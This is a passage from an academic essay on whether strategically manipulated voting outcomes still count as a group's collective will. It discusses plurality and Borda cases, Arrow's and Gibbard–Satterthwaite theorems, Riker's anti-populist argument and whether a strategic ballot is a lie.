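# Whether strategically manipulated outcomes still count as the collective will

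## Voting rules, strategic ballots and the idea that a procedure makes the collective will

Voting lets people who disagree reach a single decision. When a town elects a mayor or a committee picks a site for a school, people tend to describe the result as what the town or the committee wanted. Much academic work on voting starts from the same idea. The central question of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* is how to combine individual opinions to best reflect the "will of the group".

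The phrase suggests that the will exists before the vote and that the vote measures it, roughly as a thermometer measures temperature. Some theorists, here called *proceduralists*, hold instead that a group's will is whatever a suitable procedure produces. On their view, the group has no will until it uses such a procedure, so the result of a proper vote is the group's will and not merely evidence of it.

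Voters sometimes vote against their own preferences to get a better result, and whoever draws up the ballot can sometimes decide the outcome by leaving an option off it. If, as proceduralists hold, a group has no will apart from the procedure for such tactics to distort, the results seem to be the group's will as much as any others. Many people find that hard to accept. Whether a proceduralist has to accept it depends on what exactly the procedure includes.

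### Rules, ballots and agendas

A *voting rule* is a function that takes everyone's ballots and returns one result. Under *plurality rule*, each voter backs one option, and the option with the most votes wins. Under the *Borda count*, voters rank all the options, and each option earns points for its position in each ranking. With three options, first place earns 2 points, second earns 1 and last earns none. The option with the highest total wins. An option that beats each other option in a head-to-head majority vote is the *majority-preferred option*, or Condorcet winner. There may be no such option, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

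A ballot is *sincere* if it matches the voter's actual ranking of the options. Under plurality rule, where each voter can choose only one option, a sincere ballot is a vote for one's favourite. *Strategic voting* is casting an insincere ballot to get a result one prefers. A voter *compromises* when she ranks an acceptable option with a better chance of winning above her favourite. Some supporters of Ralph Nader did this in the 2000 US presidential election when they voted for Al Gore to keep out George W. Bush. *In Praise of Manipulation* (Dowding and van Hees 2006) discusses this example at length. A voter *buries* a strong rival to her favourite when she ranks it lower on her ballot than in her actual ranking.

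These definitions cover attempts as well as successes. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, used the term more narrowly, to mean that a person secures an outcome she prefers by misrepresenting her preferences. This small difference affects which cases are counted, because a voter who misrepresents her preferences but misjudges the race has voted strategically only under the broader definitions.

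People can also steer a result through *agenda control*, the power to decide which options are voted on and in what order. Grofman's *Some Notes on Voting Schemes and the Will of the Majority* lists techniques that committee members may use to try to turn a decision to their advantage, which include distorting their own votes, adding or removing options, and changing the order of the votes. Dowding and van Hees likewise class both strategic voting and agenda setting as *manipulation*. The word does not imply wrongdoing here. The handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* also explicitly uses it as a technical term, for strategically misreporting one's preferences.

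### Two worked cases

The *compromise case* uses plurality rule and 100 voters. Forty-eight rank A over B over C, 46 rank B over C over A, and 6 rank C over B over A. If everyone votes sincerely, A wins with 48 votes to 46 for B and 6 for C. But if three of the C supporters, who like A least, vote for B instead, B wins by 49 to 48.

B is also the majority-preferred option: 52 voters prefer B to A, and 94 prefer B to C. The sincere winner, A, would lose a head-to-head vote against either rival by 52 to 48. This can happen because plurality rule counts only voters' first choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* has a starker example, in which an option wins with 34 per cent of the vote although the other 66 per cent rank it last.

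The *burial case* uses the Borda count and five voters. Three rank A over B over C, and two rank B over A over C. On sincere ballots, A gets 8 points (three 2s and two 1s), B gets 7 and C gets none. Now the two B supporters move A below C, the candidate they like least. A drops to 6 points, B stays at 7, C rises to 2, and B wins, yet three of the five voters prefer A to B. The tactic is fragile because it relies on the other side voting sincerely. If two of the A supporters respond by putting B last, B falls to 5 points and A wins with 6.

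| | Compromise case (plurality) | Burial case (Borda count) |
|---|---|---|
| Winner on sincere ballots | A, 48 to 46 | A, 8 to 7 |
| Winner after strategic voting | B, 49 to 48 | B, 7 to 6 |
| Majority-preferred option | B | A |

The same two groups also illustrate agenda control. If C is removed from the ballot in the compromise case, B wins by 52 to 48 with every voter sincere. In the burial case, removing C means that A wins by three voters to two, because B's supporters can then rank A below nothing but B. Someone who could add a third option to a two-way Borda contest would therefore give the minority a chance to win by ranking strategically, even if nobody wanted the added option to win.

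### Why some theorists deny that a group has a prior will

The denial usually comes from a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains in detail. Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy all of five mild-looking conditions. The method must handle any set of individual rankings, always produce a ranking without cycles, respect unanimous preferences, have no dictator, and rank any two options using only people's preferences between those two.

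The theorem does not refer to a collective will, so drawing a conclusion about one takes further argument, which Dowding (2006) provides in *Can Populism Be Defended?*. No rule meets every condition one might want it to meet, so none stands out as the unique way to combine preferences. Different rules can pick different winners from the same preferences, and finding out which winner is "correct" would require measuring the group's preference, which means using yet another rule. People therefore cannot test the rules against the right answer, though they can still choose between them on other grounds.

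The compromise case illustrates the second step. Using the same sincere rankings from the same 100 people, plurality rule elects A, while head-to-head majority voting and the Borda count both elect B. The Borda scores are 146 for B, 96 for A and 58 for C. Anyone who says the group "really" wants B must explain why head-to-head comparisons reveal its will and first preferences do not, which means defending one rule over another.

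This argument seems fairly strong, but it proves less than its supporters sometimes suggest. Nobody can measure a collective will without a rule, but it does not strictly follow that there is no such will. The proceduralist has to add that a will which no information about people's preferences could ever identify would have no role in politics. That claim is plausible, but it is philosophical rather than mathematical. The rules also sometimes agree. In the burial case, plurality, the Borda count and head-to-head voting all pick A from the sincere rankings. Someone could hold that a group has a will exactly when the reasonable rules agree, though strict proceduralists deny even that.

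If the options lie along one line, such as a tax rate from low to high, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her own ideal, then head-to-head voting among an odd number of voters never produces a cycle. The middle voter's favourite beats every other option. In such cases, the idea of what the group wants seems less mysterious, although plurality rule may still select a different option.

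Dowding and van Hees take Arrow's lesson to apply to a collective will built out of people's interests. If voters are instead judging a matter of fact, as jurors do when they vote on guilt, there is a right answer independent of the procedure, and a vote can track it well or badly. Preferences need not be selfish for Arrow's lesson to apply. Dowding notes that a voter's preference may be her view of what is best for society as a whole.

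The other qualification is that proceduralism can be defended without Arrow's theorem. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had applied to groups a standard of rationality that belongs to individuals. Arrow had argued that collective preferences must form a ranking if they are to reflect rational choice, and Buchanan saw no reason to expect that of a collection of people. On this view, the lack of a group ranking is not a failure, because groups are not the kind of thing that can have one. Arrow later gave a different reason for requiring a ranking, which was that it ensures the final choice does not depend on the path by which the group reaches it.

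Dowding describes a fallback position for those who believe in the popular will but have given up the idea that one rule reveals it. One community may adopt the Borda count and another a method based on head-to-head votes. The two methods will not always pick the same winner, but each community can say that, given the rules it has adopted, the winner is its general will. Dowding calls this a weak form of populism, where populism is the belief that elections express what the people want. It is also proceduralism in the sense defined above.

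### The result of which ballots?

A community that has adopted a voting rule can still apply it to different inputs. If *f* is the rule, *s* is the list of everyone's actual rankings and *b* is the list of ballots they submit, then the claim that the collective will is "whatever the rule produces" could mean that the will is *f*(*s*) or that it is *f*(*b*).

On the *ballots-cast view*, the collective will is *f*(*b*), the rule's result on the ballots people actually submit. On the *sincere-ballots view*, it is *f*(*s*), the result the rule would give if every ballot were sincere. Dowding refers to the winner "given the rules we have adopted" and, in the next paragraph, to what the winner would be "under sincere voting", without treating these as rival accounts of the will. The two accounts conflict whenever strategic ballots change the result. In both worked cases, the group's will is B on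 the ballots-cast view and A on the sincere-ballots view.

Both views are proceduralist. Each makes the collective will depend on the rule the group uses, so a change of rule can change the answer. A proceduralist may think the groups chose badly in adopting plurality rule and the Borda count, but she cannot also say that a rule they did not choose determines what they will. She therefore cannot call B the real will in the compromise case, or A the real will in the burial case, on the ground that a majority prefers it to each rival. That would apply head-to-head majority voting, which neither group adopted.

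The ballots-cast view has the advantage of relying on public facts. Anyone can count the ballots, and the group really did produce the result together. The view's weakness shows in the burial case, where two of the five voters get their way by insincerely ranking C above A. If *f*(*b*) simply is the collective will, their tactic has not distorted anything.

The sincere-ballots view allows that a result can misrepresent the group, but it makes the collective will depend on private rankings and on a count that never took place. Vlek points out in *Allan Gibbard*, a set of slides on the 1973 paper, that manipulation has a meaning only if one also knows the honest preferences, and after a secret ballot nobody does. The political scientist William Riker used this gap to argue that no election result can be said to express a popular will. A defender of the view can reply that *f*(*s*) can exist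 even if nobody knows it. That reply is in slight tension with the argument from Arrow, which drew some of its force from the impossibility of measuring a correct result. The cases are not quite parallel, though, because the actual rankings would fully determine *f*(*s*) once the rule is in place, whereas no amount of information about rankings determines which rule is correct.

The two views can give the same result even when some ballots are strategic. If only one C supporter in the compromise case switches to B, A still wins by 48 to 47, and *f*(*b*) equals *f*(*s*) although one ballot is insincere. Agenda control can change the outcome without any insincere ballots. If someone removes C from the ballot before the vote, all 100 voters can rank the remaining options sincerely, and B wins on both views. A sincere-ballots proceduralist who objects to this needs a further claim about which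 options a suitable procedure must put before the voters.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The two views give the same answer when everyone votes sincerely, so the choice between them might not matter under a *strategy-proof* rule. Under such a rule, no voter acting alone can ever gain by casting an insincere ballot.

Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, working independently, proved in the 1970s that this hope mostly fails. Their theorem concerns any voting rule for two or more voters that meets four conditions:

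- voters may submit any ranking of the options;
- at least three of the options can win;
- the rule always picks exactly one winner;
- the ballots alone fix the winner, with no lottery.

Any such rule is either a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets her favourite among the options that can win, or not strategy-proof. A rule is not strategy-proof if, for at least one combination of actual rankings, some voter can get a result she prefers by submitting a ranking other than her true one while everyone else votes sincerely.

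Gibbard derived this from a broader result about games. He considered any arrangement in which the outcome depends on what people do, and asked when every participant has a dominant strategy, an action that serves her at least as well as any alternative, no matter what the others do. He showed that only trivial arrangements guarantee everyone such a strategy whatever their preferences. In a non-trivial vote, then, some people will sometimes have reason to consider how others are voting.

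The encyclopedia entry on social choice gives an example of a single voter manipulating a Borda count. Fifteen voters rank four options, which receive 4, 3, 2 and 1 points by rank. On sincere ballots, option z beats option x by 52 points to 51. One voter's actual ranking is y, x, z, w. She submits x, y, w, z instead, and x beats z by 52 to 51, a result she prefers. Her ballot combines compromising (moving x above her favourite, y) with burying (moving z to the bottom). She needs both changes, because either one alone would only tie x with z.

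The worked cases differ in that changing the winner outright takes more than one voter. In the compromise case, a single C supporter who defects to B does not change the winner. Dowding and van Hees make the same observation about the 2000 election, where no lone Nader supporter could have changed the outcome. The slides *Voting Theory and Fair Division* include a seven-voter case similar to the burial case, labelled as manipulation by a group, next to the single-voter definition. Plurality rule still falls under the theorem, because one voter can sometimes change the winner. If the actual first preferences were 48 for A, 48 for B and 4 for C, with the C supporters ranking B second and ties going to A, one C supporter could make B the winner by voting for B.

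Relaxing one of the theorem's conditions can make strategy-proofness possible. With only two options, majority voting is strategy-proof, because a vote for the option one likes less can only help that option. Restricting the rankings that can arise also works. When everyone's preferences fall along one line, as described earlier, rules that select the middle voter's favourite give nobody a reason to misreport. Allowing several winners at once is less help to a group that needs one mayor, because it must still break the tie. Gibbard (1977) argued in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* that the tie-breaking method is therefore part of the rule, and that if the method is a lottery, one should study lotteries directly.

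Some lotteries are strategy-proof. One draws a single ballot at random and elects the option ranked first on it. In the compromise case, A would win with a probability of 48 per cent, B with 46 and C with 6. A C supporter who voted for B would move one percentage point of probability from her favourite to her second choice, so she has no reason to do it. Another lottery draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. With the same voters, it would elect B two times in three, C one time in three, and A never.

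Gibbard thought both schemes unattractive. He then proved that, when voters rank the options without ties, every strategy-proof lottery is a mixture of equally crude components. In each component, either only one voter's ballot counts or only two fixed options can win. He judged any such mixture "grossly defective" as a way for a community to decide. A proceduralist who used a lottery to make the two views coincide would have to accept a very crude procedure.

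A rule fails strategy-proofness if there is even one combination of rankings at which one voter could gain by voting strategically. The theorem therefore does not show how often such combinations occur or how often voters exploit them. Successful manipulation usually requires a good idea of how others will vote and an understanding of the rule, and Dowding and van Hees think these demands make it difficult in large electorates. For some rules, working out the best strategic ballot can also be computationally very hard.

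How vulnerable particular rules are to strategic voting is a separate, partly empirical question. In *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, Green-Armytage (2013) simulated elections under eight rules, generating the voters in three ways. Plurality was the rule most vulnerable to compromising. The Borda count was among the most vulnerable to strategic voting overall, while the Hare method, which eliminates the weakest candidate round by round and transfers the ballots, was the least vulnerable. Such rankings depend on the model of voters and the definition of vulnerability. Laiho (2026), in *The Limits of Vulnerability to Manipulation as an Argument for Electoral Reform*, reviewed the available measures and found no consensus among them.

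The theorem shows that voters will sometimes have an incentive to vote strategically, but this is not evidence that doing so is wrong. Dowding and van Hees complained in 2006 that nearly all writers on voting simply assumed manipulation was abhorrent and went straight on to how likely it was or how to prevent it. Twenty years later, Laiho still found it "often deemed undesirable without explicit justification", and concluded that anyone who recommends a voting rule because it is harder to manipulate needs to explain what harm manipulation is supposed to do.

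## Riker's argument that manipulated results cannot express a collective will

William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that nobody can treat an election result as the people's will, because nobody can rule out manipulation. The book introduced a generation of political scientists to the theory of voting. It had almost 2,300 citations by 2013, according to *Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2014).

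Riker argued against populism, which he defined as the view that what the people as a body want ought to be policy and that the people are free when their wishes are law. He wrote, in a passage quoted at the start of *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (Ingham 2013), that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty". Policy cannot follow "what the people want" if that phrase refers to nothing.

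### Strong and weak populism

Dowding points out that Riker used "populism" for several different ideas. Riker began with the view that there is an objectively correct common interest, which citizens can discover if each votes for what she thinks it is. He then dropped this view without really attacking it and turned to elections in which people vote for what they prefer.

Dowding distinguishes two populist positions about such elections. Strong populists believe there is one correct way to represent the people's preferences. Weak populists hold the fallback position described earlier, that a community's will is relative to the rule it has adopted.

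Riker used Arrow's theorem against strong populism. He imagined an observer, Zeus, who knows the true tastes of every voter. Even Zeus could not predict the group's choice without also knowing how the group combines those tastes. A weak populist can agree, because she only asks what the choice would be under the rule the group actually uses. Riker therefore needed a separate argument against her, and he based it on manipulation. It has three premises and a conclusion:

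1. No rule is the uniquely correct way to combine preferences, so a group can have a will only relative to a rule it has adopted.
2. People can manipulate every acceptable rule, through strategic voting or agenda control.
3. The ballots do not show whether anyone has done so.
4. Therefore nobody can read any result as the group's will, even relative to the adopted rule.

Riker puts the argument very bluntly in his last chapter, in a passage that Bet On It's *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy* quotes. Riker argues that manipulated outcomes are meaningless because they are manipulated, and that "unmanipulated outcomes are meaningless because they cannot be distinguished from manipulated ones". The passage is about vote-trading, in which people exchange support on different issues, and Riker called it possible and even probable that the practice is common. Elsewhere in the chapter he described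 manipulation in general as "frequent but unidentified". It matters a good deal whether his argument requires manipulation to be frequent or merely possible.

### The assumption about sincere ballots

If nobody can tell whether the ballots in an election were sincere, nobody can be sure who would have won on sincere ballots. To conclude that nobody can tell what the group willed, Riker must also assume that the group's will is the sincere winner, *f*(*s*). He seems to have assumed this. Dowding reports that Riker identified the general will with the electorate's sincere preferences, and that his critic Gerry Mackie did not challenge this.

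A proceduralist who holds the ballots-cast view rejects this assumption. She takes the collective will to be *f*(*b*), whether or not anyone voted strategically, so she can accept all three of Riker's premises and still deny his conclusion.

Riker's description of his opponents comes close to this position. According to Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, Riker took populists to hold that voting defines the general will. Someone who believes that has no obvious reason to check the result against private preferences. Ingham finds a clear historical example in Thomas Hobbes, who held that the people's will in a democracy is what a majority of the popular assembly declares. Hobbes thought that citizens outside the assembly are just a crowd, with no will of its own. Ingham argues that results like Arrow's do not threaten a purely procedural theory of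 this kind, because it includes no claim about how laws relate to citizens' preferences.

The ballots-cast view escapes Riker's argument, but only by accepting that a group can will the option most of its members like least. Suppose five voters use the Borda count. Two rank A over B over C, two rank B over A over C, and one ranks C over A over B. If all vote sincerely, A wins with 7 points, against 6 for B and 2 for C. If A's supporters and B's supporters instead rank each other's candidate last, C wins with 6 points, against 5 for A and 4 for B. The ballots-cast view then counts C as the group's will, although four of the five voters like C least.

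Groups do make decisions that most of their members regret, and those are still the group's decisions, so one can accept that a manipulated result is the people's will. But then it is hard to see why the people's will ought to be policy, or why people are free when it is law. The proceduralist has to explain the result's authority in some other way, perhaps by the equal say that each voter had. If she objects to burying (insincerely ranking a strong rival low), she has to say that it wronged someone or that a suitable procedure would have excluded it.

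### How much depends on the rule

People unwilling to accept that consequence can keep the sincere-ballots view and dispute Riker's premises instead. In *Is Democracy Impossible?*, Mackie disputed the premise that the collective will depends on the choice of voting rule. He argued that the examples in which reasonable rules disagree establish only a logical possibility. Real people's rankings are at least mildly correlated, and with such rankings the reasonable rules tend to pick the same winner.

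The evidence for Riker's argument is mixed. Kurrild-Klitgaard retells one of Riker's examples, in which scientists ranked possible trajectories for spacecraft. Two voting methods selected one set of trajectories, two others selected a second set, and plurality rule would have selected a third. Kurrild-Klitgaard also discusses Warren Smith's analysis of the 2009 Romanian presidential election, in which Traian Basescu won the run-off with 50.33 per cent. Smith calculated from opinion polls that majorities preferred each of two eliminated candidates to Basescu, and that there was very probably no candidate whom majorities preferred to every other.

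Ingham adds that the reassuring studies of mass electorates concern short lists of options. Suppose instead that an assembly must divide a budget among three uses, and that whenever a member likes one division at least as well as another, she prefers a compromise between them to the second. These preferences sound reasonable, but they almost never produce a majority-preferred division, and when they do, an arbitrarily small change in them can remove it.

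Mackie is probably right that the choice of voting rule matters less in ordinary elections than textbook examples suggest, but if he means this to cover politics generally, he is probably wrong. The reply helps strong populists more than weak ones, who already accept that the collective will is relative to a voting rule.

Levmore argues in *Public Choice Defended* that even a partly arbitrary democratic result comes from among the options that could win majority support, whereas a dictator may impose something no majority would accept. Majority voting therefore limits how arbitrary the result can be. Plurality rule does not guarantee this limit, since in the compromise case sincere ballots elect A, who would lose to either rival.

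### Whether anyone can know the sincere winner

Mackie mainly objects to the premise that ballots do not show manipulation. He accuses Riker of wrongly inferring that because manipulation may go undetected in any one election, it may go undetected in all elections taken together. Dowding compares this mistake to that of a husband who is unsure what his wife just said and concludes that he can never be sure what she has said. Dowding agrees that Riker sometimes reasons this way, but thinks Riker's main claim does not depend on it.

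Observers can often infer more from the ballots than Riker allowed. Suppose 100 people vote under plurality rule, and A gets 80 votes, B gets 15 and C gets 5. For B to be the outright sincere winner, at least 34 voters must have B as their favourite. Only 20 people voted for anyone other than A, so at least 14 of B's supporters must have voted for A, abandoning a candidate who would have won a sincere vote. The same is true for C. This could happen if many people wrongly thought their favourite had no chance, but they would gain nothing by it, and opinion polls would often reveal it. An observer can therefore be fairly confident that A was the sincere winner.

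In the compromise case, by contrast, an observer sees 49 votes for B, 48 for A and 3 for C, which fits a sincere win for B as well as it fits what actually happened. Riker's doubt therefore has some force in close contests among several options and much less in lopsided ones. Vote totals also cannot show whether somebody kept a popular fourth candidate off the ballot.

Riker could reply that manipulation is frequent as well as possible, so every result is suspect. But to show that someone manipulated a vote, one has to know what the voters preferred and what would otherwise have happened, and to show that manipulation is frequent, one has to know this about many votes. In the chapter *The doctrine of democratic irrationalism* (2003), Mackie calls Riker's central argument self-contradictory. Manipulators also need to know about voters' preferences, since an agenda-setter cannot plan a successful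 sequence of votes without a good idea of how preferences are distributed. Riker's historical cases of manipulation all rely on claims about what particular people wanted.

Two points in Riker's defence do little to support his argument. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem establishes that manipulation is possible without requiring anyone to know actual preferences, and a manipulator may know things that outside observers do not. But the theorem shows only that manipulation is possible, not whether it happens sometimes or always. If Riker cites evidence that manipulation is common, he concedes that people can often find out what voters preferred.

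A demand for certainty seems to have misled Riker. Saunders (2005) summarises Mackie's complaint that Riker sets an unrealistically high standard for knowing what someone prefers, and Bet On It makes a similar criticism. Suppose manipulation changed the winner in one election out of five, and nobody could tell which. Someone who assumed that every winner would also have won under sincere voting would still be right four times out of five. Such results may be too unreliable for some purposes, but they are hardly meaningless.

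### Tactical voting as the normal case

Dowding defends Riker on other grounds. He guesses that at most 5 to 10 per cent of votes are tactical in the usual sense, but he thinks almost all votes are tactical in a broader sense. The ballot rarely includes the person a voter would most like to see in office, and writing in that person's name would achieve nothing, so she chooses among people who might win. Arrow's theorem concerns people's rankings of all possible states of society, and a vote among a few candidates does not reveal those rankings. Dowding concludes that Riker was right that voting does not reveal our true preferences.

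This argument changes what counts as a sincere vote. Dowding's typical voter may rank the options on the ballot in her true order of preference, which has counted as sincere so far. He does show, however, that the sincere winner depends on which options are available, so a proceduralist who identifies the will with the sincere winner needs to specify the list of options.

Dowding illustrates the difficulty with an example adapted from Mackie. Nine people use the Borda count to choose one of six drinks for a reception. Beer is the only alcoholic option. Five of the voters come from a business school and rank beer first and coffee second. The other four are teetotal theologians, who rank coffee first and beer last. Coffee wins by 40 points to 25.

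The organiser wants alcohol, so he adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka. The business school ranks all four between beer and coffee, while the theologians rank them below beer. Now beer wins with 61 points to coffee's 56, although everyone has voted sincerely and nobody has changed their mind about beer and coffee. The theologians can respond by reversing their ranking of the alcoholic drinks, which puts beer at the bottom. Beer falls to 45 points, and coffee wins again with 56.

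The theologians' insincere ballots replaced the group's will with something else if the longer list sets the standard, but restored it if the shorter list does. The sincere-ballots view does not settle which list is right.

Dowding also compares voting with buying and selling. Someone who buys a pint of beer instead of champagne reveals what she prefers given her budget, not that she prefers beer as such. House sales involve open manoeuvring. A seller who would accept £280,000 asks for £320,000, a buyer who would pay £300,000 offers £260,000, and they settle on £290,000. Dowding asks why people should tolerate such manoeuvring in markets and condemn it in democracy. The comparison is limited, because the buyer can walk away from the deal and an outvoted citizen usually cannot walk away from the result.

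Still, his advice to interpret choices in light of the constraints people face seems sensible, and it counts against Riker's conclusion. An election result indicates what voters settled on, given the candidates, the rule and their beliefs about how others would vote. That is less than strong populists hoped for, but it is still an intelligible meaning, and a ballots-cast proceduralist needs little more.

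### Elections as a way to remove rulers

Riker still thought elections had value. On the account he called liberalism, their purpose is to let voters remove officials, and the voters need not have any collective view about policy. He described the outcome as "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto". He nevertheless hoped that it might prevent tyranny and make officials responsive, according to a passage from a 1999 book by John Mueller quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2021). Dowding explains that the veto works by deterrence, since an official who fears losing office has a reason to avoid oppression, corruption and incompetence.

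Mackie argues in *Plebiscitarianism against democracy* (2003) that Riker's own argument undermines this account. If election results are arbitrary, voters in effect remove officials at random, and an official who may lose whatever she does has little reason to behave well. Dowding replies that by "arbitrary" Riker meant that a result need not reflect voters' sincere preferences, not that it is random. Such a result may still be quite predictable. Deterrence only requires that bad officials lose more often than good ones. If corrupt incumbents lost 60 per cent of their elections and honest ones lost 40 per cent, voters would often remove the wrong person, but officials would still have a better chance of re-election if they were honest.

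It is a good reply, but Riker cannot adopt it without changing the rest of his argument. Bad officials will lose more often only if votes correlate at least somewhat with what voters think of them. Election results are then imperfect evidence of voters' preferences, which is all that a sincere-ballots proceduralist claims to have. Dowding denies that this correlation supports populism. He is right about strong populism, because the correlation does not single out one correct rule. It is harder to see how Riker could rely on this evidence himself while denying it to weak populists.

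Riker might answer that removing an official is simpler than choosing a policy, since majority voting between two candidates is strategy-proof. But many elections have more than two candidates, and when there are only two, a weak populist can equally well call the winner the group's will.

Ingham objects that Riker requires too little of elections. If an incumbent kept her seat unless a challenger won a majority and 100 dice all landed on six, voters could remove her, so the system would meet Riker's requirement, but she would have almost no reason to fear them. Riker could instead require that any majority be able to guarantee an incumbent's removal. In response, Ingham describes a country where anyone may stand for office but only members of a privileged class do. They all favour the same policies, which other citizens may detest, and none of them minds losing to another. Voters can remove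 any incumbent, but the policies stay the same. To explain what is wrong with this, Riker would have to say that policy should respond to what citizens want, an idea he had dismissed as empty.

Ingham's imaginary country is also awkward for the ballots-cast view. A proceduralist who holds this view must either accept that country's election results as the people's will or say what a suitable procedure requires beyond an open contest and an accurate count. The view is easier to defend when citizens vote on policies directly, because any majority can then block a proposal it dislikes.

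## Whether a strategic ballot is a lie

When Jean-Charles de Borda proposed his points system to the French Academy of Sciences in 1770, Condorcet and other critics objected that voters could gain by misstating their preferences. Borda's answer, which Dowding and van Hees quote, was "My scheme is only intended for honest men". He did not deny that people could exploit the rule, but he thought they would be at fault if they did.

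Dowding and van Hees call the thought behind this reply the *sincerity argument*. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In casting a ballot, a voter asserts that she ranks the options in a certain way.
2. A voter who votes strategically asserts a ranking that is not hers.
3. Asserting a false ranking is wrong, or at least spoils any result that relies on it.
4. Therefore strategic voting is wrong, or at least spoils the result.

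The third premise contains two different complaints, that a strategic ballot is a lie and that it spoils the result. A lie can be wrong even if it changes nothing, so the first complaint applies even to a burier whose tactic fails. The second, like Riker's argument, presupposes the sincere-ballots view, so a ballots-cast proceduralist has to reject it. She can still think that strategic voters behave badly, provided the first premise is true.

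### What a voter does in casting a ballot

On the *report account*, a ballot is a report of what the voter prefers, like an answer to a survey. If a polling firm asks which candidate you like best and you name your second favourite, you have given a false answer and made the firm's figures slightly wrong. If voting is like this, the first premise is true and the charge of lying is fair. The account fits the sincere-ballots view, on which voters' actual rankings are what matter and ballots are a way of collecting them.

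However, most elections are not much like surveys. Laiho reports an objection from Gschwend and Meffert (2017), in *Strategic voting*, that voters are rarely asked for a true ranking. The instruction on a typical ballot paper is to vote for one candidate, not to mark the one the voter would most like to win. A C supporter who marks B in the compromise case has followed that instruction, and it is hard to find anything false on her ballot.

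The objection is weaker for ranked ballots, many of which ask for a first choice, a second choice and so on. "Choice" might mean what the voter likes or what she decides to support, so the wording does not settle whether a strategic ranking is a lie. But a voter who marks C as her second choice when she likes C least is saying something false, or close to it. Instructions can remove the ambiguity, as when a company pays people to mark whichever of two AI-written answers they prefer.

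On the *judgement account*, a voter states an opinion about the common good. The classic source is Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *The Social Contract* (1762). In Book II, Rousseau distinguishes the general will, which aims at the common interest, from the sum of private wills. In Book IV, he explains that when citizens vote on a law, they are asked whether it conforms to the general will, not whether they like it. Each citizen votes her opinion on that question, and if she loses, she learns that she was mistaken. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* describes Rousseau's citizens as reflecting alone on what is right for society before they come to the assembly.

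People can misstate their opinions. A citizen who believes that a new tax would be good for the city, but votes against it to save herself money, has given an opinion she does not hold. Rousseau's account of a man who sells his vote fits many strategic ballots fairly well. In that account, the man's fault is that he answers the wrong question. The assembly asks whether the measure would benefit the state, and he replies that it would benefit some person or party.

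It fits others less well. Suppose a citizen thinks C would be best for the city, B nearly as good and A a disaster, but votes for B because C cannot win. She was asked which option is best and gave an answer she believes to be false, but she did so for the city's sake. On the judgement account, this is still an untruth, though a well-meant one. Rousseau mostly avoided the problem because his assembly votes for or against a single law, and with two options nobody gains by voting against her actual ranking.

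A proceduralist can agree with Rousseau that citizens should vote on their honest opinion of the common good, and that someone who does not is being dishonest. But she rejects his claim that the votes reveal a general will that already exists, about which the losing side must have been mistaken. If she also holds the ballots-cast view, she cannot say that a dishonest vote concealed what the group really willed.

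On the *choice account*, a voter uses her share of power to push the result in one direction. Her ballot is more like a move in a game than a statement. A chess player who sacrifices her queen is not asserting that she would rather be without it. Moves can be clever, foolish or unfair, but they are not true or false, so the first premise is false and the charge of lying fails.

This account seems to fit public elections best. *The Many Faces of Strategic Voting* explains tactical choices by voters' desire for their votes to be effective, which would be an odd desire if a vote were a report. Dowding and van Hees mention an unpublished manuscript in which the political theorist Brian Barry denied that there is any proper distinction between sincere and strategic voting. Barry thought that people have preferences and vote accordingly in the situation they are in. Public argument about elections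 often takes this for granted. After the 2000 US election, many people criticised Ralph Nader's supporters for voting for him. If a vote were a report of the voter's favourite candidate, that would have meant criticising them for answering truthfully.

The choice account still allows that some votes are insincere. Some theorists value voting partly as a way for people to express themselves. Dowding and van Hees reply that a voter who compromises still expresses her will, since she hopes the candidate she votes for will win. They concede that someone who votes for one option to help another seems to express her will less well. Her vote resembles cheering for a team she hopes will lose, which is pretence, if not quite a lie.

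Even on the report account, a false ballot is an unusual kind of lie. After a secret ballot, nobody knows how any particular voter voted, so nobody can be misled about her. Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, make honest testimony one of two conditions that separate acceptable influence on people from manipulation. That condition applies easily to a voter who misleads her neighbours about her vote in the hope of changing theirs. It is much harder to apply to the ballot itself, which changes the count without changing anyone's beliefs. People can also lie to their neighbours before a two-candidate majority vote, where strategic voting never helps a voter, so a strategy-proof rule would not prevent dishonesty in politics.

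### Sincere manipulation

Dowding and van Hees keep the idea of sincerity but argue that some strategic votes are sincere. They start from the point, familiar from Dowding's beer and champagne example, that someone who chooses the best thing she can afford makes no false claim about what she likes. Other people's actions can put an option out of reach just as a budget can. Someone who longs for the new Harry Potter novel may stay at home on release day because she expects the shop to sell out before she reaches the front of the queue, and nobody would call her insincere. A Nader supporter who votes for Al Gore is likewise choosing from the options other voters have left available.

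To make this exact, Dowding and van Hees assume that everyone outside a certain group votes sincerely. The group, which may be a single voter, can *manipulate sincerely* if there is some option for which all of the following hold:

- each member submits her actual ranking with that option moved to the top and everything else left in order;
- the option then wins;
- every member prefers it to the sincere winner;
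- no other ballots would get the group a result that all its members like better.

The compromise case passes the test. Three C supporters actually rank C over B over A, but they submit B over C over A. B wins. All three prefer B to A, and they could not have elected C however they voted.

Dowding and van Hees illustrate insincere manipulation with four voters, a status quo and two reforms, Y and Z. The option with the most first places wins, but the status quo wins if there is a tie for the most, even if it was not one of the tied options. The first voter ranks Y over Z over the status quo. The second ranks the status quo over Y over Z. The third ranks Z over the status quo over Y, and the fourth ranks Z over Y over the status quo. On sincere ballots Z wins with two first places, which is the worst result for the second voter. If she votes for Y instead, Y and Z tie with two each, and the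 status quo wins. She gets her favourite by voting for Y without wanting Y to win, so a budget can't explain her vote.

The burial case does not meet the definition, though it is harder to classify by intuition. The two B supporters put B first on their ballots, and B won, so in one sense they voted for what they wanted. But B was already at the top of their actual rankings, so moving B to the top changes nothing, and A wins. Moving A or C to the top does not help them either. They succeeded only by moving A below C.

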